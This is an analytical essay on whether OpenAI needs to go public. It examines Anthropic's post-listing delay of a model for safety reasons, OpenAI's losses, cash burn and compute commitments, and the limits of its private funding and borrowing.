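The study fits OpenAI's position unusually well because it compares companies that filed for an IPO and went public with companies that filed and then withdrew. But patents are a poor measure of progress at an AI lab, which keeps many of its best ideas secret. Inventors may also have left the newly public companies because they could finally sell their shares. OpenAI staff have been able to sell theirs privately for years, so some of those departures may already have happened.

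### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic gave investors a strange decision to react to only eleven days after its shares began trading. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company was delaying its next model. Anthropic had pushed back pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it could make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to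 improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic's shares rose after this, though Altman's argument implies that shareholders would dislike it. They opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.86%, at $106.45. The company's market value rose by $190 billion in a day, to $1.42 trillion, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

The $190 billion gain can't be attributed to the delay alone. 정 also mentions bargain hunting after the previous week's fall, and other AI shares rose that day, with Google's parent Alphabet up 7.4%. Anthropic's shares had already gained more than 10% in the session before the announcement. Anthropic had also reportedly found weaknesses in encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors may have bought the shares because this suggested that its AI was more capable than they had thought.

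Anthropic's IPO prospectus had already disclosed that the company delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This may well have been the same delay. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, so people who bought the shares had been told to expect decisions like this one.

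The episode shows that a newly listed AI company can postpone its most important project without its share price collapsing. That is evidence against the strong version of Altman's claim, that the stock market would make such decisions nearly impossible. It is much weaker evidence about a year-long delay, or one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers. Lawsuits and activist campaigns also take longer than a few days to appear.

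OpenAI also held back a model while it was private. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI and Anthropic, which was already public, thus accepted delays for safety reasons within about two months of each other, though only Anthropic faced the stock market's reaction. Two cases can't show whether OpenAI would have released the model if it had been listed, but they give no sign that it needed to be private to hold the model back.

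### How far a company's structure can protect it

A company can list and still keep control away from its new shareholders. Many technology founders, including Zuckerberg, hold special shares with ten votes each. Such shares would not have helped Altman in 2023, when he had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation offers stronger protection, because an activist investor can't threaten to replace the directors as long as the Foundation keeps its power to choose the board. Anthropic has a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has authority over some of the company's board seats and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

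Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which gives their directors a legal defence if they put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the directors' duty to a public purpose could conflict with investors' financial interests and reduce the value of its shares.

Listing slightly weakens this protection. Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. To do so, they must own 2% of the shares if the company is private, which is about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, but only $2 million worth if it is listed. Far more people could therefore sue after a listing, though such a suit would be hard to win because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

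These structures solve the problem of control, which Altman stressed in 2023, but leave most of the annoyances of being public. OpenAI would still have to publish accounts and could still be sued over a misleading statement, and its employees could still compare its share price with Anthropic's.

Private investors want returns too, and some have more influence than any ordinary public shareholder. When SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in 2025, it kept the right to cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Amazon also attached conditions to $35 billion of its money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blamed the dangers of the AI race partly on companies competing for market share and investors' cash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed when he wrote that in September.

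Investors and employees can still pressure a private company's board into reversing an unusual decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without warning on 17 November 2023. The company had no publicly traded shares and no quarterly report due, and the nonprofit's directors had full legal control. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge five days later.

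## How much money OpenAI needs

Altman's main argument for going public is that OpenAI needs a lot of capital. OpenAI forecasts that it will spend about $85 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and 2027. But it held more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, so it could probably get through 2027 without an IPO. Its plans for 2028 through 2030 would cost far more than it has.

### Where the money goes

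OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give the best breakdown of its costs. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them, and the Financial Times independently verified them. They show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion, or 56% of the total, on research and development, which includes training new models, running experiments and paying researchers. Another $7.5 billion went on the cost of revenue, which for OpenAI is mostly the computing needed to answer customers' requests. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion and administration $1.57 billion.

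Computing is the largest expense in both research and serving customers. Microsoft alone accounted for $17.2 billion of OpenAI's expenses, half the total. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that as research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training, and about $6 billion as cost of revenue. Staff are expensive too, but OpenAI pays them partly in shares, which uses no cash.

Data centres aren't listed separately because OpenAI mostly rents computing from companies that build and own them. Those companies need land, electricity, chips and usually loans, and lenders want evidence that a customer has promised to pay. OpenAI therefore has to sign contracts years before it knows how many customers it will have.

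Suppose OpenAI agrees in 2026 to rent $10 billion of computing a year for five years, starting in 2028. It pays nothing in 2026 and reports no loss from the deal, but its commitments rise by $50 billion. If customers turn out to need only half of that computing in 2028, OpenAI still owes $10 billion a year. If it had not signed and demand turned out to be high, it would have to turn customers away.

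### Losses and cash burn

News reports about OpenAI's finances use several measures that sound alike:

- The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue. It includes shares given to staff.
- The net loss also takes in interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes.
- Cash burn is the cash that the company spends beyond what it takes in.
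- Compute commitments are contracts to pay for chips, data centres and cloud capacity in future years. They affect losses and cash burn only as the payments fall due.

The table shows how far apart the first three can be. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Measure | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
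| Operating loss without share-based pay | – | about 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Net loss | 38.5 | 21.3 | – |
| Cash burn | 8.0 | 3.7 | – |

The net loss for 2025 is so large mainly because of an accounting rule. Before the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's investors held rights that they could convert into shares, and the company had to count those rights as debts. As OpenAI became more valuable, those debts grew, and the increase counted as a loss. Zitron puts this loss at $41.55 billion, including a change in the value of some warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). The accounts assign $21.8 billion of the full $60.35 billion net loss to other holders and the remaining $38.5 billion to OpenAI itself.

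The Financial Times put the charge at roughly $30 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That figure may leave out the part that fell on other holders. Without the charge and other non-cash items, such as share-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft, OpenAI lost about $8 billion. Its cash burn for the year was also about $8 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The $38.5 billion figure comes from audited accounts, but it is a poor guide to how much money OpenAI had to raise.

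The Energy Mag also reported that the charge was not expected to recur after the restructuring. But in the first quarter of 2026, a similar charge from revaluing investors' rights added $12.4 billion to the net loss, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first three months of 2026, according to documents it gave its shareholders, which The Information reported on (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, Reuters). Its net loss was $21.3 billion, almost six times as much. Rogelberg mistakenly reported in Fortune that the $3.7 billion was net losses and credited the number to Zitron, whose article covers only 2024 and 2025.

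OpenAI's cash burn that quarter was $5.6 billion smaller than its operating loss. Share-based pay accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference. The rest may come from unpaid bills, computing credits, and subscriptions that customers had paid for in advance. OpenAI will eventually have to pay those bills, so that part of the spending is only delayed.

The Wall Street Journal reported a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times reported on 1 December that the loss was about $13.5 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the Journal's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which accounts for the difference.

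### OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI's spending rose sharply in the second half of 2026. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information attributes these forecasts to people familiar with OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's previous forecast, made in February, was that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, which was far too low.

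OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter. To reach a total of $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn $41.3 billion in the other three quarters, or almost $14 billion a quarter. Yang attributes the increase mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including an AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device.

OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than in an earlier forecast, so weak sales can't explain its greater need for cash. If that forecast also dates from February, OpenAI's expected cash spending for the year has risen by about $25 billion, and higher revenue covers only about $5 billion of the increase.

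OpenAI looks likely to reach the revenue figure for 2026. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, and it expects almost $13 billion in the fourth.

The forecast for 2027 is much less certain. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, or an average of $8.75 billion a month, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). At the end of September, its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month. If sales stayed at that level throughout 2027, OpenAI would bring in less than half the revenue it expects.

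OpenAI has missed its projections before. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. But revenue grew almost 50% between the second and third quarters, and three more quarters of growth at that pace would take it well past the average the 2027 plan requires.

### What OpenAI has promised to pay for computing

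An April 2026 analyst note from the research firm PitchBook, *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at more than $1.15 trillion and breaks them down by supplier.

| Supplier | Commitment | What OpenAI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | Custom AI chips and systems |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Cloud capacity, at $60 billion a year from 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Cloud capacity |
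| Amazon Web Services | $138 billion | Cloud capacity |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | AI chips and systems |
| AMD | $90 billion | AI chips |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Cloud capacity |

These amounts add up to $1.25 trillion, not $1.15 trillion. Rolfes probably took the total from a November 2025 list, made before OpenAI added $100 billion to its $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Several of the amounts are also uncertain. Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia announced their deals in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power the chips will use, and the dollar values for Broadcom and AMD are estimates. The $100 billion listed for Nvidia matches the amount Nvidia said in September 2025 that it might invest in OpenAI, so that entry may be an investment in OpenAI rather than spending by OpenAI.

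Rolfes gives a yearly amount only for the Oracle contract. At $60 billion a year, it would run for five years, until the end of 2031. Rolfes pointed out that one year's payment was more than the $53 billion of net revenue OpenAI then projected for 2027. OpenAI now projects $105 billion, and the payment is a little over half of that.

The other common figure, about $600 billion, is OpenAI's target for spending on computing, which it gave investors in February 2026. It differs from PitchBook's total partly because it stops at 2030, when OpenAI would have paid Oracle $240 billion and still have $60 billion left to pay. The $600 billion is also what OpenAI plans to spend, whereas PitchBook added up the headline value of every deal, whether or not OpenAI buys that much.

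OpenAI soon went back to planning for higher spending. 杨 reports that OpenAI estimated the cost of its computing deals at about $750 billion up to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation gives $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. That is about 43% more than February's target, though Stan notes that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending.

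February's target was much lower than the $1.4 trillion of commitments that Gerstner had asked Altman about a few months earlier, and OpenAI presented it as a more moderate plan. These changes do not necessarily mean that OpenAI renegotiated its contracts, because a company can lower its target without a supplier agreeing to accept less. The contract change that is easiest to trace, with Amazon, increased OpenAI's commitments.

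Most of the $856 billion would fall late in the period. OpenAI's total cash spending in 2026 should be about $80 billion (its revenue plus its burn), and only part of that is for computing.

### How long the cash would last

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had $40 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*. If it burns $85 billion over the next two years, it will need another $45 billion. The $122 billion round that closed in March more than covers this, even without the $35 billion that Amazon made conditional.

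A calculation from September 2026 is more useful, because much of the money from that round had arrived by then. 杨 reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion. It still had to cover its costs for the last quarter of 2026 and all of 2027.

There is no published figure for the last quarter's burn, so the table below assumes $18 billion, somewhat above the average for the last three quarters of the year. That would leave OpenAI with $82 billion at the start of 2027. The table also assumes that OpenAI raises no new money and collects its revenue in cash during the year.

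The result for a bad year depends on which costs fall with revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's gross margin was 39%, so it spent 61 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. In the table, research, staff, marketing and all other costs are fixed. If revenue is a quarter below plan, OpenAI loses $26 billion of sales and could save at most $16 billion on serving customers.

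| Case for 2027 | Revenue | Saving on serving customers | Cash burn | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue on plan | $105 billion | None | $40 billion | $42 billion |
| A quarter below plan, serving costs fall in full | $79 billion | $16 billion | $50 billion | $32 billion |
| A quarter below plan, serving costs fall by half as much | $79 billion | $8 billion | $58 billion | $24 billion |
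| A quarter below plan, no costs fall | $79 billion | None | $66 billion | $16 billion |

The last row may be closest to what would happen in the first year of a slump. OpenAI rents most of its computers under long contracts, so it would still have to pay for computers that customers had stopped using. It could use them for research, but this wouldn't save any cash.

OpenAI has money left in every case. If revenue is on plan, it would have about $19 billion at the end of 2027 even if it burned nothing in the second and third quarters of 2026 and the whole $41.3 billion in the fourth.

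But no sensible company would let its cash run that low. Under its plan, OpenAI would spend about $145 billion in 2027, or $12 billion a month. The $42 billion in the first row would cover three and a half months of that spending, and the $16 billion in the last row would cover less than six weeks. To keep enough cash for six months of spending, OpenAI would have to raise about $30 billion by the end of 2027 if revenue is on plan, and about $57 billion in the worst case.

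OpenAI's larger need for money comes after 2027. The July presentation projected that the company would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. Subtracting the $85 billion forecast for 2026 and 2027 leaves about $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI would have to raise roughly $150 billion of that even if everything went to plan in 2027. The estimate is rough because the July projection is older than the forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

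The amount OpenAI needs also depends heavily on sales. The presentation projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If revenue fell a quarter short in that year alone, OpenAI would take in $87.5 billion less than projected, which is more than it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 combined.

OpenAI did not immediately need money when it announced its draft S-1 in June. It had $73 billion at the end of March, and in February it had forecast that it would burn $25 billion over the whole year. The Decoder concluded at the time that OpenAI didn't need fresh capital, though a price war could change that. The need for capital is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to prepare for an IPO, but it doesn't explain well why the company would have to hold one in 2026.

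### What Altman wrote on 8 June

Altman named OpenAI's three goals in an essay he wrote with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) described the essay as setting out what OpenAI expects to do with any capital it raises, and as an implicit pitch to investors.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) explains OpenAI's goals, including a personal AGI for everyone. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They write that the company is entering a "third phase", in which it has to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. The essay doesn't mention the IPO, raising capital or what OpenAI would spend the capital on.

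All of this would take an enormous amount of computing. If OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth as much AI as they need, it has to pay for the machines before most of those people pay anything, and many of them never will. The essay therefore suggests why OpenAI wants so much money, though this is an inference, and the essay gives no reason to raise the money from the public.

### Whether OpenAI has to spend this much

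Sceptics argue that OpenAI needs so much capital because it chose to commit to so much spending. Rolfes wrote that its infrastructure obligations are fixed while its revenue is not, and that Anthropic had only about a twelfth as many. Anthropic's revenue then overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, which weakens the case that the company with the largest contracts will sell the most.

金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026) reports that some investors made almost the opposite complaint to the Financial Times. They said OpenAI uses non-binding commitments to show how much it will spend, which makes its true position hard to judge. Both criticisms can be right, but only about different contracts. OpenAI needs the money for binding commitments whatever happens to its sales, but it can cut non-binding spending when money is short. To the extent that its commitments are non-binding,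 it needs an IPO less than the headline totals suggest. Outsiders can't tell how much of the total is binding until they can read the S-1.

OpenAI answered these investors by saying that its annualised revenue rose by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, almost 100 million of whom pay.

Friar, the chief financial officer, had argued in January 2026 that more computing capacity earlier would have brought OpenAI more customers and revenue sooner. Her evidence was that capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while annualised revenue grew at about the same rate, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

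A shortage of computing plausibly held back OpenAI's sales in those years, since the company needs machines to serve its customers. But computing and sales would also rise together if OpenAI bought more computers whenever demand grew. Other factors also contributed to the strong third quarter. Bloomberg credited new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

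More revenue has not yet reduced OpenAI's losses. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while its costs, excluding share-based pay, rose by $4.1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about $1.24 of extra costs. Some of those costs are for research that may pay off later, so the ratio could improve. As of late 2025, OpenAI did not expect this to happen quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's plans showed operating losses reaching about three-quarters of revenue in 2028 because of spending on computing.

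## How much private investors could supply

OpenAI's plans would require it to raise roughly $150 billion between 2028 and 2030 even if 2027 went well. Private investors committed $122 billion in a single funding round in March 2026, which suggested they could supply that much. But when OpenAI sought another $30 billion in the autumn, it had secured only about $11 billion by early December. Most of the March money had come from three companies, two of which were OpenAI's suppliers.

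### Where a private company finds tens of billions

A private company negotiates with investors one at a time, and few can put $10 billion into a single business. A pension fund that has $200 billion and limits each company to 1% of its money can invest at most $2 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would need 15 such funds for a $30 billion round, so it has relied on a few much larger backers.

SoftBank is the clearest example of a backer that can keep investing only as long as it can borrow. It had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI since September 2024 when it agreed in February 2026 to add $30 billion, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. It borrowed all of its first $10 billion payment, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same for the next $10 billion in July.

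Large backers often pay in stages. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of its March 2025 commitment that April and another $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. By December, OpenAI had completed the restructuring that SoftBank wanted. Staged payments give an investor time to find the cash and a chance to hold some back if the company misses a condition. But they don't increase the total, and the company can't spend the full amount when it announces the round.

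Suppliers can afford to invest on terms that other investors would refuse, because some of the money comes back to them as sales. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of a customer's new shares, and the customer might spend all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has then spent a net $4 billion, so it still profits if the shares turn out to be worth half what it paid. The deal is much worse for the chipmaker if the customer would have bought the chips anyway.

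Some suppliers offer their own shares instead of cash. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI rights to buy AMD shares as an incentive to make "substantial purchases" of its chips. But suppliers have their own spending to fund, and little reason to pay for a customer's purchases from their rivals. GeekWire reported that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026.

In March, OpenAI raised money from wealthy individuals through banks for the first time. It got more than $3 billion, which is roughly what it forecasts it will burn each month in 2027. The fund manager ARK Invest also agreed to put OpenAI shares into several exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy. These funds can't buy much either, because US rules let them hold only 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell quickly, such as shares in a private company.

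### What investors committed in March

Bloomberg gives the three largest commitments, which add up to $110 billion, or 90% of the round.

| Backer | Commitment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion due on 31 March, the rest on conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | OpenAI announced no schedule |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
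| Everyone else | $12 billion | OpenAI announced no schedule |

"Everyone else" includes Microsoft, the wealthy individuals and the two dozen investment firms that OpenAI named, so OpenAI depended on very few of its many backers.

Judging by its bank balance, OpenAI received roughly 30% of the $122 billion at once. It held $40 billion at the end of 2025 and $73 billion at the end of March, despite burning $3.7 billion in between. About $37 billion must therefore have come in, presumably nearly all of it from this round.

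Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 27 February, confirms that part of its investment was tied to an IPO. Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but OpenAI could require the purchase only by reaching certain milestones or by listing in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), required OpenAI to give Amazon notice of a planned listing after submitting a confidential S-1 and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI filed its S-1 publicly, whichever came later. If OpenAI had given notice on 1 March 2027 and filed publicly on 15 March, Amazon would have had to pay on 29 March, a day before the road show could begin.

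The confidential draft of June 2026 therefore didn't oblige Amazon to pay anything. A public S-1 would have, even before any shares traded, if the other conditions were met. For instance, OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to approve the purchase. The commitment would also end if the two companies ended their collaboration agreement.

Amazon blacked out the milestones OpenAI had to meet before Amazon would release its money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). GeekWire doubted this because Altman had told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". But his remark doesn't rule out the condition, since reaching AGI would have released Amazon's money rather than ended the deal.

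Amazon paid even though OpenAI had not gone public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites a 31 July filing. Amazon gave no reason. OpenAI may have reached a milestone, or Amazon may have wanted the shares, which it could still buy at February's price. A milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy everything that was left, so the separate payments suggest that at least the $13.7 billion was voluntary, though a delayed regulatory approval could also explain the split.

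When OpenAI announced its draft S-1 on 8 June, it was still waiting for at least $21.3 billion from Amazon. That gave it one concrete reason to move closer to a listing, but within eight weeks the reason no longer applied.

OpenAI also agreed to buy more from the suppliers that invested in it. IFR (2026), a financial news service, reported that Nvidia invested as part of a commitment from OpenAI to buy more of Nvidia's chips. On the day Amazon promised its $50 billion, OpenAI expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. If OpenAI spends the $100 billion evenly, it will have paid Amazon $50 billion of it after four years.

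OpenAI needs computing power anyway, so it benefits from getting cash now in return for purchases later. But the March total overstates what investors would give OpenAI to spend as it pleased. A fund that sells no chips or cloud services can make its return only on the shares.

### The autumn round

OpenAI went back to investors less than six months after closing the March round, before SoftBank's last payment was due.

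| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | It cuts the valuation to $1.25 trillion and asks investors to sign by the end of the following week |
| 30 October | The deadline arrives, and OpenAI cuts the target to about $20 billion |
| 2 November | Reports put the amount secured at about $11 billion |
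| 1 December | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has extended the deadline because of weak demand |

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn*, reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, a US investment firm. OpenAI presented the money as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. It was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, so this investment was also linked to a computing deal.

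Reports disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. According to Dina, CNBC reported that it does not, making it a pre-money valuation. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) attributes a post-money figure to the Financial Times.

The $1.25 trillion figure is probably a pre-money valuation. CNBC had its own sources for the deal, while HedgeCo.Net was summarising another outlet. OpenAI also kept the figure the same when it cut the round by $10 billion. That leaves the price per share unchanged if the figure is pre-money, but if it were post-money, OpenAI would have been raising its price slightly while investors were pulling out, which is hard to believe. The difference is small, because raising the full $20 billion would take the post-money valuation to only $1.27 trillion.

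This pre-money figure is best compared with the $852 billion post-money valuation from March, since both exclude the new investors' money. Ignoring any shares OpenAI issued in between, for example to staff, it was asking for a price 47% higher than the March investors had paid. Its first target of $1.4 trillion was 64% above the March valuation.

### The fall in AI shares

Technology shares began to fall soon after OpenAI started looking for money. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and had fallen 7.8% by 30 October. Alphabet's shares had dropped 12% the day before. Some investors then reduced their commitments to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

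The Nasdaq fell 2.9% on 30 October alone, the day of OpenAI's deadline. Investors had doubted that week whether the biggest cloud companies would earn enough on their data centres and chips, HedgeCo.Net reported, and several large technology companies had published capital spending figures or forecasts below analysts' estimates. The same doubts applied to OpenAI, which was raising money to pay for computing.

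Falling share prices hurt a private round because its price stays fixed for weeks. An investor who thought $1.25 trillion was fair on 22 October could buy shares in other AI companies more cheaply by the end of the month, and sell them at any time. Investors who lose money on the stock market may also have less to spend on private companies.

The fall explains the smaller round better than it explains the lower valuation. Investors had objected to a $1.4 trillion valuation by 22 October, before the sharp falls of the following week. Anthropic's listing in November then gave them a public price to compare with. 金融界 reports that some investors in both companies wanted OpenAI valued at least 20% below Anthropic because OpenAI loses much more money. With Anthropic worth about $1.4 trillion, that would put OpenAI at $1.12 trillion or less. Two OpenAI investors told the Financial Times that the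 company might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly.

The banks' wealthy clients seem to have shown little interest. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of his clients had shown any, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). One adviser's clients are a small sample, but his account matters because OpenAI had planned to sell shares to wealthy individuals after the first investors signed.

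### Whether $11 billion is a poor result

The autumn round was better than it may sound. OpenAI secured $11 billion in a falling market, compared with $6.6 billion in its whole October 2024 round, and at almost eight times that round's $157 billion valuation. The money would cover more than a quarter of its forecast cash burn for 2027, and it still had more than $100 billion in the bank at the end of September.

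The March round also looks less impressive without its three largest backers. The other investors put in $12 billion, at a much lower price per share. The Financial Times named SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX and several venture capital firms among the investors it expected in the autumn, though not all of them had committed. It did not name Amazon or Nvidia. So demand from ordinary financial investors may have changed little between March and November, but in the autumn OpenAI lacked a new backer on Amazon's scale.

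The shortage of private money was partly a disagreement about price, since OpenAI could probably have raised more by selling shares at a lower valuation. Selling $30 billion of shares at March's $852 billion valuation would have given new investors 3.4% of the company, compared with 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may have preferred a smaller round to a lower price that would unsettle its staff and weaken its position in an IPO.

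Even so, OpenAI can't pay for its plans with rounds of this size. It expects to burn about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or $64 billion a year. Investors had found one $11 billion round difficult, and OpenAI would need almost six a year to cover that burn.

### What OpenAI can borrow

OpenAI itself had hardly borrowed anything by the spring of 2026. In October 2024 a group of banks gave it a three-year credit line, which let it borrow up to $4 billion as needed. The interest rate was one percentage point above a standard overnight rate, or just over 6% at the time, according to NBC New York. OpenAI did not have to pledge any assets as security. By March 2026 it had expanded the line to about $4.7 billion but had not used it.

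That is a cheap loan for a company with such large losses. Several of the banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, also earn fees from IPOs and may have lent on good terms to win that business. In any case, $4.7 billion would last about six weeks at the cash burn forecast for 2027.

OpenAI's partners have borrowed far more. Fortune (2025) relays a Financial Times count of $96 billion in November 2025:

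- SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion.
- The investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data centre builder Crusoe had taken $28 billion of loans.
- Oracle and Vantage, another data centre company, were discussing $38 billion more with banks.

OpenAI's partners borrow to build data centres and repay the loans from the rent OpenAI pays them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive on the strategy: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" The debt doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts, but OpenAI still pays for it through the rent, and the partners' lenders lose money if OpenAI stops paying.

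Lenders are more cautious than shareholders because they gain less from success. If OpenAI's value triples, a shareholder triples their money, but a lender gets only the agreed interest. If OpenAI fails, the lender can lose most of the loan. A company that spends more than it earns also has to pay interest with money from new investors, so it may default as soon as they stop investing.

Default risk quickly makes loans expensive. In a hypothetical example, a lender makes a one-year loan of $10 billion to a company with a 10% chance of default. If the company defaults, the lender recovers only $4 billion and gets no interest. To earn 5% on average, the lender has to charge about 12%. The borrower then owes $1.2 billion in interest, which adds to its cash burn and makes a default more likely. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of OpenAI's chance of default.

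OpenAI also has no rating from a major credit agency, 金融界 reports. This makes borrowing harder because many insurers and bond funds can buy only rated debt. The company rents most of its computers, so it has few assets to offer lenders as security, and AI chips lose value quickly.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, suggested a government guarantee as one way around this. It would "really drop the cost of the financing", she said, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI seeks government backing to boost AI investments*. With a guarantee, taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI failed. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, still wrote to the company, worried that taxpayers would end up "on the hook for OpenAI's bills".

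An IPO would probably also help OpenAI borrow. Lenders could read its accounts every quarter, and the company could sell more shares to repay a loan. The money raised in the IPO would also give lenders some protection, because shareholders lose their investment before lenders do.

### Private money and the June filing

The autumn shortage cannot have caused the June filing, because nobody had seen the shortage yet. When OpenAI announced its draft S-1, it had closed the largest private round in history ten weeks earlier and still expected at least $41 billion from Amazon and SoftBank. The contract that Friar signed with Amazon on 27 February has a clause about a confidential S-1, so OpenAI was already thinking about the steps toward a listing that winter.

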